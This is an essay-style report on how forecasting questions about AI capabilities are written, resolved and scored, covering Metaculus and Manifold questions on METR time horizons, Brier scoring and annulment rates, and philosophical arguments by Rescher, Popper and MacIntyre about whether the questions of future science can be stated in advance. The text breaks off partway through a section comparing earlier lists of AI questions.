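# Forecasting questions about AI capabilities: which cannot be resolved in principle, and which are only hard to resolve

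## How a forecasting question is written, resolved and scored

A forecasting question is a question about the future that comes with rules for settling it. Forecasters answer with probabilities, which are compared with the outcome once it is known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that lists artificial intelligence among its main subjects, pools the forecasts of thousands of people. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast.

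Many AI questions on forecasting sites concern capabilities: whether a system will do a particular thing by a certain date. Many of these resolve without dispute. Others end in dispute or never resolve, because the test they relied on went out of use or a key word never had an agreed meaning. Some philosophers also doubt that people today can state the questions that later science will care about. Looking first at how a working question is put together helps show which of these problems make a question impossible to resolve and which only make it hard.

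### The parts of a question

The blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) runs a yearly contest with Metaculus. Its readers suggested all the questions for the 2026 contest, *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which had a $10,000 prize pool. One question is about the time horizons of AI models, which the research organisation METR estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* quotes Metaculus's short description, under which the answer is Yes if METR estimates during 2026 that some model has a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability.

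The description has four working parts:

- The event is an estimate by METR of three hours or more at 80%.
- The date is any time in 2026.
- The source of evidence is METR.
- The resolver, meaning whoever applies the written criteria and declares the answer, is Metaculus. Manifold's copy simply follows Metaculus's ruling.

This question resolves on a measurement, which is not quite the same as a capability. If a model gains the ability in December and METR measures it in February, the answer is No. Metaculus's rules allow both questions that track what an organisation publishes and questions that use the organisation as a stand-in for the truth. Metaculus concedes that the wording often does not make clear which kind the writer intended.

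Dates and answer ranges need similar care. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers models released by 31 August 2026 but stays open for two more months so that measurements have time to appear. Its answers are ranges such as "8 to 12 hours", and the text specifies that this range includes exactly 8 hours but not exactly 12, so a result on a boundary fits only one answer.

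gentic.news (2026), a secondary source, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos reached the three-to-four-hour range at 80% in late May 2026. If METR's own figures confirm this, the answer to the three-hour question is Yes, seven months before the deadline.

Decision analysts check the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test, also called the clarity test. It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can see every future event and document but cannot guess what anyone meant. The wording passes if the clairvoyant could answer the question without first asking what a word means. The test belongs to the tradition of Ronald Howard, who coined the term "decision analysis" in 1964 according to *The Clarity Test*, a page by the consulting firm Strategic Decisions Group.

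A clairvoyant couldn't answer "Will AI be able to do three-hour jobs by the end of 2026?" because it doesn't specify which jobs, who would take three hours to do them, or how often the AI must succeed. The METR version is much clearer, but a clairvoyant who read only the short description would still need to ask whether a preliminary figure counts, whether METR's central estimate or the bottom of its error range must exceed three hours, and what happens if METR changes its set of tasks halfway through the year. One commenter on the Manifold page said he would already "bet on n/a", meaning cancellation, because he expected the task set to become inadequate.

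Question writers usually fix a vague question by asking about something countable instead. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* recommends replacing "Will Congress do a good job?" with whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, and preferably specifying whose poll decides. But Congress can do a good job and still be unpopular. The countable measure can always differ from what the writer wanted to know, and for AI capabilities it often does.

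### Scoring

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. At one point Manifold's traders had the three-hour question at 79%, or about 0.8. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

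Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 0.8 averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting 0.8 but 0.8 by reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same forecaster expects 0.16 from reporting 0.8 and 0.20 from reporting 1. For a forecaster who believes q and reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative in p is 2(p − q), which is zero at p = q, so the honest report gives the lowest expected score. A rule with this property is called proper.

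For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community forecast. A forecaster who gave a 67% probability to everything that then happened would score about the same. The score on a single question means little, because events that a good forecaster puts at 80% should still fail to happen one time in five. Comparing forecasters' skill takes many resolved questions, because the Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome.

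### When there is no answer to score

Metaculus leaves a question unscored in two cases. It resolves the question as Ambiguous when what happened is unclear, because reports conflict or the expected data source is no longer available. It annuls the question when what happened is clear enough but the question is not, for instance because the criteria don't cover what happened or an unstated assumption turned out to be false. Metaculus introduced this distinction in April 2023; before then, it resolved both kinds of question as Ambiguous. Many people use "annulled" for both, as does the study below.

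Some questions are flawed from the day they open. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so, which the writer did not know, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. Other questions can resolve Yes but have no clear way to resolve No, so realistically they will either resolve Yes or be annulled. Forecasters who notice this can safely raise their probabilities, which is one reason Metaculus annuls such questions.

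If a named source goes defunct, Metaculus administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question forbids this. They can also reverse a resolution that turns out to be wrong. For a few important questions, Metaculus names a person or panel in advance to decide the resolution. In its competitions, Metaculus has sole discretion over the final decision. It normally rejects any proposed question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

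Annulment favors people who were wrong over people who read the criteria closely, because it erases the losses of the first group and the gains of the second. In the Manifold discussion *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user argues that traders should ask for clarification before they bet, and that a trader demanding cancellation afterwards is a strong sign against cancelling. Metaculus leans more towards annulment, holding that if two careful readers reach different but reasonable interpretations, scoring either of them would be unfair.

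### How often questions fail

The best recent numbers come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a study by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Language models wrote forecasting questions, filtered them, and resolved them a few months later.

They began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles but including 500 revenue forecasts for large US companies. For each text, a web-searching AI agent proposed rough questions, and another agent developed each into a full question with definitions, dates and a source, producing 14,073 drafts. Other agents graded every draft. They kept a draft only if it received the top grade for overall quality, the top grade for lack of ambiguity, and a "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent would be able to resolve it. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained,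 about one draft in nine.

The questions covered events between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and the resolver ran in January 2026. It consisted of three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of which had different instructions. When the three disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke the tie. In all, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No, and 5 were annulled.

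An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found that three needed annulment. Assuming at the outset that every rate was equally likely, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with roughly 8% historically on Metaculus. The automated resolver gave two wrong answers and missed two annulments among the 100, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% by the same method (interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

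The three annulled questions could not be resolved because data was missing. For one, a US government shutdown stopped the collection of the figures. For the other two, the source named in the criteria did not publish the figure needed, although the agents had checked for this problem and passed both questions.

A sample of 100 is too small to show that the machine-written questions were better than those on Metaculus, because the interval extends above 8%. Outside experts who read 149 of the machine-written questions before the outcomes were known rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The comparison is also uneven because Metaculus hosts questions that run for years, which it says are harder to write well.

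The resolver was also biased against annulling questions. If about 3% of the 1,499 questions were flawed, it should have annulled about 45, but it annulled 5. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. The resolver therefore probably gave most of the flawed questions a Yes or No, and forecasts on them were scored.

The set was still good enough to rank forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 0.149, and the smaller or older models did worse. A forecaster who gave every question a 29% chance of Yes, the share that resolved that way, would have scored about 0.207.

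These rates do not carry over very far to questions about AI capabilities. The largest groups of questions concerned regulation, US policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases. None of the twelve topic groups was about AI, and the closest to technology was a group of 58 questions on space launches. Bosse and colleagues say that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology. Every question also ran for about three months at most. A government statistic usually keeps its definition and publisher over that time, but an AI benchmark may not, and much more can change before a question about 2035 resolves. The 4% is better read as a floor, because it was measured after heavy filtering and on easier questions.

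### Four conditions

A question that is going to resolve has to meet four conditions.

1. Somebody can state it now.
2. Its words fix an answer, whatever happens.
3. Evidence for that answer can be had.
4. The evidence comes in time and at a bearable cost.

A question is not yet askable if the concepts needed to state it do not exist. Nobody in 2015 could have written the METR question, because METR's time horizon did not exist. This is different from a question that can be stated but has no answer.

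A question is unresolvable in principle if its wording doesn't determine an answer, or if no evidence for the answer could ever be obtained, unless its terms let someone decide the outcome. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* has such a clause. If no AI system does so and no late negative result appears, the market resolves to its author's estimate of the probability that an existing system could. The clause guarantees a resolution, but it also means that traders are partly forecasting the author's judgment.

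The clairvoyance test checks only a question's wording. A clairvoyant needs no evidence, so a question can pass even if nobody else has a way to find out the answer.

A question is hard to resolve, rather than unresolvable in principle, when the only obstacle is time or cost. One of the FutureSearch questions was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders before the end of 2025. The answer is in a public database, but the Gemini agents got it wrong because they searched the web, found no report of new names, and concluded that the answer was No. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average in the study and up to 55, so a fair number would have broken Metaculus's 15-minute rule even though they had valid answers.

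Whether a question is impossible to resolve or only hard to resolve often depends on the wording of its resolution criteria. If the criteria allow only one source and that source never publishes the figure, the question cannot be resolved. If they also let the resolver use an equivalent source, the same question is merely laborious, provided someone else has the figure. The shutdown is a harder case because, if nobody counted at the time, there is no equivalent source to use.

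None of the four conditions requires the answer to be predictable. The best forecast for the coin toss at the start of a football match is 0.5, which always scores 0.25, but the question resolves within seconds. Metaculus uses coin flips to make the related point that people can forecast the odds accurately even though they cannot forecast the result. If a machine tossed the coin inside a sealed furnace that melted it before anybody looked, the best forecast would still be 0.5 and a clairvoyant could still name the side, but nobody could ever score the forecast.

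## The argument that the questions of future science cannot be foreseen

People can forecast the answer to a question only if someone can state the question now. Some philosophers think nobody can yet state many of the questions that future scientists will care about, because those questions depend on discoveries nobody has made. If they are right, any list of questions about AI in 2035 written today will leave out much of what turns out to matter. The argument has several versions, which differ considerably in what they prove.

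### Every answer raises another question

The oldest version is Immanuel Kant's claim that each answer we get from experience raises a new question. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, made this a principle about science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he reasoned that science never runs out of questions because every answer supplies a fact that at least one further question presupposes.

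A question's presupposition is what someone asking it takes for granted. "What is the half-life of californium?" presupposes that californium exists and decays at a steady rate. Physicists first made californium in 1950. Before that, nobody had reason to ask the question, and Rescher adds that the scientists of antiquity could not even have understood the answer.

Even if the principle is true, the new questions need not come as a surprise, because many of them are easy to write in advance. If METR finds a model with a three-hour time horizon, the next question is when a model will reach six hours, and anybody can write that question before the three-hour result comes in.

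It also does not follow that any question is unanswerable. René van Woudenberg, reviewing Rescher's book *Ignorance*, points out that there can always be some unanswered questions even if each one is eventually answered. Similarly, a queue may never empty even though everyone in it is eventually served.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper aimed his version at what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can read off the future, as Marx thought he could read off the end of capitalism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. In slightly different words, it runs:

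1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history on the model of theoretical physics.
5. So historicism cannot do what it sets out to do.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper supports that step by remarking that if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we shall only know tomorrow. This is true mostly because the word "only" already rules out knowing it today. Nobody knows today what a share will cost tomorrow, but people can still predict with some confidence that the price will be within 10% of today's. Popper granted that the remark was not a logical proof and said he had a separate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives that proof's conclusion as the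 claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. This report discusses that claim later, with the formal impossibility proofs.

McDonough also traces step 2 to Popper's view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. A clock does the same thing every time, and you can take it apart to find a fault, whereas a cloud keeps changing shape. Popper thought that even clocks might be a little cloudlike. This view is a reason to be modest in long-term forecasts about anything, scientific or not, but it is no reason to think that people will lack the words for a question or the means to settle it.

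McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, so his forecast failed for the reason Popper gives. But his question, whether mass starvation would become inevitable, used ordinary words and would have been fairly easy to resolve with a date and a death toll added. Similarly, Marx expected the socialist revolution to come first in the most advanced capitalist country, which was then England. The question "In which country will the first socialist revolution happen?" could still be resolved, and the answer was Russia.

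Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. McDonough suggests that Marx's books helped capitalists prevent the revolution by showing them weaknesses in their system, some of which they could fix. Similarly, a laboratory could read a published AI forecast and change its plans. The forecast would then be wrong, but the question would still resolve as usual.

The argument's conclusion does not fully follow from its premises, a problem raised by the title of Peter Urbach's 1978 paper, "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?" Steps 1 and 2 imply step 3 only for the parts of history that new knowledge decides. The date of the next US presidential election is also part of the future course of history, and no discovery in physics is likely to change it.

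Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, reconstructs the argument and defends it against some of its critics, but concludes that it itself rests on a weak form of historicism. This historicism may enter at step 1. Popper can draw a conclusion about the future only if knowledge keeps growing and keeps shaping events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this extremely likely, which is a prediction about the long-run course of history.

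Popper's conclusion also applies only to unconditional scientific prophecies about human history, of the form "Y will happen". He accepted conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", and thought them typical of natural science. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and a society is neither. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

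To answer most AI forecasting questions, forecasters have to make something close to a prophecy, and they often do so by extending a trend. But they attach a probability, so they commit themselves to much less than Marx did. On questions resolved in 2021, Metaculus's community forecast scored far better than always answering 50% would have, so some prediction about human affairs is possible. This doesn't show that prediction works over longer periods, because Metaculus opened in 2015 and none of those questions had run for much more than six years.

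### Having the concept already

In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a version of the argument that applies to concepts. In his example, which he credits to Popper, somebody in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the hub and the axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, so it is no longer a future invention. The University of Turku's *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), a blog post, quotes MacIntyre's general conclusion that nobody can predict an invention or discovery which consists essentially in working out a radically new concept.

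The argument holds for discoveries that consist of a new concept, because spelling out the concept in a forecast already amounts to discovering it. But many discoveries can be described before anyone makes them. People could describe a flying machine for centuries before they could build one.

Even when a concept is new, this problem affects only forecasts that describe the concept. The Stone Age forecaster could have said, "Within ten years, one person will move a stone that now takes four people to move." This forecast is about what people will be able to do, not how they will do it, so it doesn't need to mention the wheel, and anyone there ten years later could check it.

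Questions about AI capabilities usually have this form. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a question about it could be worded the same way even if the model worked on principles that nobody has thought of yet. MacIntyre's argument applies much more strongly to questions about the methods inside future AI systems. For example, "Which technique will have replaced today's training methods by 2035?" may have an answer that nobody alive today could write down.

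The same blog post describes a second problem, citing a 1973 argument by Maurice Finocchiaro. Suppose people already have all the concepts they need, and a theory implies that scientists will discover some fact. According to the post, people who don't already believe the fact don't have enough reason to believe the theory, so they aren't justified in predicting the discovery. The discovery would give them enough reason, but by then it would be too late to predict it.

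The discovery of Neptune looks like a counterexample to this argument. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that Newton's mechanics was correct and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found the planet close to that position. Adams and Le Verrier had plenty of reason to trust Newton's mechanics before anybody saw Neptune, though perhaps not enough to *know* that the planet was there. But a forecaster doesn't need to know, and somebody who gave Neptune's existence an 80% chance in 1845 would have had good grounds.

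### The question agenda

Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, an article in the journal *Mind & Society*, extends the claim from the answers of future science to its questions. Nobody today, he argues, can say what will be on its question agenda, meaning the questions that scientists at a given time can state and think worth asking. The core of the argument can be put like this:

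1. Every question uses concepts and takes some facts for granted.
2. Future science will have concepts and facts that nobody has today.
3. Some of its questions will depend on them.
4. So nobody today can write a complete list of its questions.

This much seems right, but it is a fairly weak claim, because a list of questions can be incomplete and still contain most of the ones that matter. Rescher makes a stronger claim, that most of the questions scientists now work on could not even have come up a generation ago. He supports this claim about proportions with examples rather than a count. For AI, old lists of questions provide some evidence, and the next section compares them with what people went on to ask.

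Rescher's examples differ in kind. In one, the owner of an ancient sword could not have asked about its carbon content or electrical conductivity, because the owner had neither concept. In another, Louis Pasteur accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture of chicken cholera, and they fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture, strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. Rescher uses the story to show that research often leads to questions nobody was looking for.

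But the question Pasteur stumbled on, whether a weak dose of a disease protects against a strong one, needed no new concept. Edward Jenner had been protecting people from smallpox with the milder cowpox since 1796. Anybody could have asked the same question about chickens, but it seems that nobody had thought to. Question writers can make such oversights less likely by asking more people or by writing questions more systematically, though neither method helps when the concept needed to state a question is missing.

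Rescher also cites the Nobel laureate physicist Robert Millikan. After the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, Millikan wrote that an appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap was highly improbable. Millikan understood the question but got the answer badly wrong. His mistake is good evidence that experts are poor at forecasting science, but it has no bearing on whether they can state the questions of future science.

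The agenda also depends on what scientists will think worth asking, and today's views may be a bad guide to that even when the words for the questions already exist. The University of Turku post describes an argument by Paul Feyerabend, as summarised by the philosopher Jamie Shaw, that people judge whether research is worth pursuing by the standards of their own time, which the research may overturn. Galileo's programme, for example, did not fit what his contemporaries accepted. Similarly, a panel that picks the hundred most important questions about AI for 2035 applies today's standards, so some of its questions may seem irrelevant by then, though all of them may still resolve.

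### How much change to expect

In *The Philosophy of the Future of Science* (2021), Veli Virmajoki, a philosopher at the University of Turku, grants that there are legitimate worries about predicting discoveries but argues that people can investigate a wide range of other questions about future science. The University of Turku post, which draws on his work, makes three objections to the usual argument.

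First, the argument assumes that science will change radically. If today's theories were secure, judging future research by them would do no harm. And if the future of science is unpredictable, we can't predict that it will be revolutionary.

Charles Sanders Peirce thought that later discoveries would matter less and less, as when explorers fill in ever smaller gaps on a map. He noted that the chemist William Wollaston had made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own day could not match them. If Peirce was right, most future questions will be refinements of present ones and fairly easy to anticipate. Rescher replies that new concepts keep replacing the map itself. The history of science largely supports him, but inferring future upheavals from past ones is the sort of extrapolation from a trend that Popper warned about.

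The second objection is that people can usefully predict things other than the results. For example, they can judge that a planned experiment is good enough to show whether fusion power will be profitable, even if they don't yet know the answer. This objection matters most for forecasting, because "Will we have the answer by 2035?" is often easier to forecast than "What will the answer be?"

The last objection is that the study of the future should aim at understanding rather than at predicting particular events. The University of Turku's *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* applies this view to the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider. It sorts the possible futures by whether anybody builds the collider, whether it finds anything, and whether the outcome leads physicists to rethink their theories. Such scenarios can prompt good questions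 but cannot replace them, since nobody can score a scenario.

### Detail against security

Rescher allows more prediction than his claim about the agenda suggests. He sees no inherent problem in predicting *that* scientists will make a certain discovery or solve a certain problem, but he thinks nobody can predict the content of the discovery.

This rests on a rule he applies to estimates in general, that the more detailed a forecast is, the less secure it is. His example is a tree that looks about 25 feet high. An observer can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, nearly certain that it is between 15 and 35, and completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards.

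Probability theory contains a strict form of the rule. If every way for A to happen is also a way for B to happen, then P(A) ≤ P(B). So "An AI system will prove a famous conjecture by 2035" is at least as probable as "An AI system will prove a famous conjecture by 2035 using a method invented after 2030".

A question writer can therefore always find something safe to ask about, but safe questions do little to identify the better forecasters. If everybody gives an event a 99% chance and it happens, everybody gets the same Brier score of 0.0001.

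A forecast can be secure without being vague. "Between an inch and 100 yards" is a very wide range, but its limits are exact, so a tape measure would settle it. "Quite tall" is no more informative and might never resolve. A writer who is unsure about the future should widen the range and keep its limits exact, as Manifold did with its ranges of hours.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes a related argument, that it seems impossible to assign meaningful probabilities without a list of possible outcomes. Statisticians call this list the sample space. It is easy to write down for a coin toss, but nobody can do so for future innovations, because new goods put old ones to uses that nobody had imagined. The article gives an example from evolution. Some early fish had lungs, which happened to affect their buoyancy and later evolved into swim bladders.

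The possible answers to a yes-or-no question can always be listed, because the event in the criteria either happens or doesn't. When a question has several answers, its writer can add "none of the above", so a question on which of five techniques will dominate AI research in 2035 will still resolve if a sixth does. The article does identify a real difficulty in deciding what probability to give "none of the above". Forecasters can look at how often such catch-all answers have turned out to be correct, but they can't add up the chances of techniques they have never heard of.

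### What this means for question writing

The argument limits which questions people can list, but it doesn't show that a question already on the list will fail to resolve. Once a writer has stated a question in understandable words, given it a date and named a source for resolving it, a later discovery can't undo that. The discovery may make the question boring or show that one of its assumptions was false, but a careful writer can allow for a false assumption when writing the question.

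Somebody might ask, for example, what mass the collider will measure for the particle that makes up dark matter. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whom the second University of Turku post quotes, objects that nobody has evidence that dark matter consists of particles. If it doesn't, the question has no answer. The question "Will the collider's operators announce by 2060 that they have detected a dark matter particle?" resolves No in that case, and also if nobody builds the collider.

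A forecasting question can even be about concepts that don't exist yet, such as "Will at least 10% of the papers at a named AI conference in 2035 have a title containing a technical term that appears in no paper published before 2027?" A program could count the titles, given a rule for what counts as a technical term and a large enough archive. Similar questions across many fields and years would also test Rescher's claim that most of the agenda is new each generation.

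### Naming what nobody can yet describe

The conference question works because it refers to future terms without using any of them. Similarly, someone can bet today on "the winner of the 2030 World Cup" without knowing which team that will be, because the phrase will identify one team once the tournament is over. Philosophers call such a phrase a definite description.

In the same way, a question can be about "the test most used by AI laboratories in 2035". This is harder than the World Cup example because everybody knows what a football team is, while the test may measure something nobody can yet imagine or name. The phrase can still refer to that test. MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply, because the description contains only the familiar concepts of test, use, laboratory and year.

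Suppose a writer poses the question "By the end of 2035, will any AI system have scored above 90% on the test most used by AI laboratories in 2035?" It needs some revision before it can be resolved.

The description has to fit exactly one test. The question writer must say which companies count as AI laboratories, perhaps the ten that spent the most on computing that year, and what counts as using a test, perhaps publishing a score on it when they release a model. Two tests may tie, so the criteria need a tie-break, such as taking the older test. The laboratories may also stop publishing scores, so the writer has to decide in advance whether the question would then resolve No or be annulled.

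The rest of the question also has to make sense for whatever test fits the description, which is easier to overlook. A writer in 2015 who asked about "the best-known measure of AI progress in 2026" might well have got METR's time horizon. Its results are lengths of time, so a threshold of "above 90%" would have been meaningless. The rest of the question therefore has to be as general as the description. "Will the publisher of the test have reported that an AI system did better than every human it tested?" should remain answerable through most changes in how people design tests, provided the answer is No when the publisher tested no humans.

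Forecasters could still estimate scores on the most used test in 2035 without knowing what it will be about. Laboratories have little reason to keep reporting a test on which every model gets nearly full marks, so the most used test will probably be one on which the best systems still differ. That is a reason to lower the probability of a near-perfect score. But forecasters can't reason about the test's contents, so they could do little more than guess at questions that depend on them, such as which part models will do worst on.

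Descriptions can also turn out to fit nothing. Le Verrier's "planet that disturbs Uranus" turned out to be Neptune. In 1859 he proposed another planet, which came to be called Vulcan, close to the Sun, to explain why Mercury was also straying slightly from its calculated path. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 without such a planet, using his new theory of gravity. Nobody in 1859 could have asked a question about Mercury that used the theory's central concept, the curvature of space and time. Because Vulcan does not exist, "How heavy is Vulcan?" has no answer. "Will astronomers confirm a planet inside Mercury's orbit by 1920?" would still have resolved No, although the reason would have surprised forecasters in 1859.

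### Declaring a question unanswerable

Rescher also concludes that, because nobody can say what scientists will one day know or be able to do, nobody can safely say that a particular scientific question will never be answered. Such questions are traditionally called insolubilia. He thinks there may be some, but that we are in no position to identify them. In his 2012 article, he reasons that we can learn what is possible only from science, and that scientific views of what is possible keep changing. "Splitting the atom", for example, once sounded like a contradiction in terms.

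The standard cautionary example comes from the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers might determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but could never by any means study their chemical composition. This must have seemed obvious, since chemists needed a sample to work on and no one could collect one from a star.

Joseph von Fraunhofer had collected some of the evidence two decades earlier, when he mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight without knowing what caused them. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff, working with Robert Bunsen, found that each chemical element absorbs and emits light at its own set of wavelengths, so the dark lines show which elements are in the Sun's outer layers. Within a few years astronomers were identifying elements in other stars the same way.

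In 1868 astronomers noticed a yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element, and Norman Lockyer concluded that a new element produced it. This is another case of naming by description, because "helium" meant only "whatever produces that line" until William Ramsay isolated the element on Earth in 1895.

Comte stated his question clearly and had the concepts needed to ask it. He mistook a question that was hard to resolve for one that was unresolvable in principle, because he assumed that the only way to get the evidence was the one he knew.

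The limits to science proposed by the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond have held up better. In an 1872 lecture he named two, the ultimate nature of matter and the problem of consciousness, and closed with the Latin word *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". In 1880 he expanded the list to seven "world riddles" and called three of them permanently unknowable: the nature of matter and energy, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations.

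Du Bois-Reymond argued that even somebody who knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain would not understand why its owner feels anything. This argument doesn't depend on missing instruments, so new ones can't refute it the way the spectroscope refuted Comte, and philosophers still debate it. Rescher's point still applies, because du Bois-Reymond was judging by the explanations available to the physics of his day, and what scientists accept as an explanation has changed before.

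The mathematician David Hilbert rejected the *ignorabimus*, declaring at Königsberg in 1930, "We must know, we will know." As a forecast about science, this has no better foundation than du Bois-Reymond's. If we can't foresee the future of science, nobody can guarantee that every question will be answered, or that some question never will be. Mathematicians can sometimes prove what a given method can't do, and the limits that Kurt Gödel and others found in mathematics are discussed later.

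Neither side of this quarrel offered a good forecasting question, because "never" has no deadline. "Will anyone ever explain consciousness?" can resolve Yes but can't resolve No as long as people can still work on it. Adding a deadline makes it more like an ordinary forecasting question. If Comte had asked whether chemists would identify an element in a star by 1900, he could have given it a probability of 1%, and the question would have resolved Yes decades before the deadline.

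If we have no way to measure what a question about AI asks about, which is the kind of reason Comte had, that usually supports calling the question only hard to resolve. A contradiction in the question itself is a much better reason to call it unresolvable in principle, and the exceptions that Rescher allows are of this kind.

### Ideas that nobody will ever have

In one of Rescher's weaker examples of the unknowable, a safety measure such as a new traffic light surely saves lives, but nobody can ever tell whose. Van Woudenberg replies that an all-knowing being could tell, because it would know who would have been hit without the light, and that in some cases people may know this too. He distinguishes ignorance that more information could remove, ignorance that comes from the limits of human minds, and ignorance of things that are unknowable to anyone. By his account, ignorance in the traffic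 light case is at most of the second kind. But a forecasting site has to rely on human resolvers, so it cannot use a fact that only an all-knowing being could learn.

Van Woudenberg does accept Rescher's argument from "vagrant predicates", Rescher's term for descriptions that must fit something, although nobody can ever know what. One is "an idea that never occurs to anybody". There must be such ideas, but as soon as somebody identifies one, it has occurred to somebody and no longer fits the description. Another is "an integer that nobody ever individually specifies". People will only ever specify finitely many of the infinitely many integers, so such integers must exist, but nobody can give an example.

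Only questions whose true answers would become false if anyone gave them are affected. "Is there an idea that will never occur to anybody?" can easily be answered yes. "Which idea will never occur to anybody?" has true answers, but no future science could supply one, because the idea would then have occurred to somebody. The obstacle is in the question's wording, not in the obscurity of the future, and would remain whatever anybody discovered.

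Van Woudenberg thinks that Rescher's list includes too much. One entry is "an event that no one ever mentions". While hiking in the Yukon, Van Woudenberg once saw a hare jump into the water, and no one else did. If he had never told anyone, he would have known of an event that no one ever mentions. He is right that such events can be known, but they still belong on the list for forecasting purposes, because resolving a question means announcing its answer, and he could not have done that without mentioning the hare.

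The same trap is possible with AI. The question "Which ability of today's models will nobody ever notice?" may well have a true answer, but nobody can publish it, because that would require noticing the ability. A single published report would settle the question "Will researchers report by 2030 an ability of a model released in 2026 that its developer had not described at release?", even though the abilities it concerns are just as unknown today.

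## How well earlier lists of AI questions anticipated later ones

Rescher claims that most of the questions scientists now work on could not have come up a generation ago. Researchers have published lists of questions about AI's future, which allow a partial test of this claim. Ten years is less than a generation, but AI has changed so much since 2016 that a list from that year should already look dated if Rescher is right.

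### Where the questions came from

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 responded. One part of the survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and at least 24 respondents considered each task. The survey team developed its questions by interviewing machine learning researchers.

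Around 2019, a group that had been writing AI questions for Metaculus released an open database of 76 AI questions. They had found that most earlier public questions, including many of their own, had flaws such as ambiguous terms or loopholes, so they rated each question on how well it avoided these. They also started a dictionary of AI terms. Its *Open Problems* page suggests writing definitions like mathematical functions, with the debatable numbers as inputs. For example, "HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000)" would mean a system that outperforms the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

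For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts which questions AI forecasters should work on. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Fifteen of the 32 invited experts took part, and twelve of them rated the suggested questions from 1 to 5. Most of the questions were about methods, not events. The one rated most important, with an average of 4.62, was how best to check forecasts of AI progress against historical data or near-term results.

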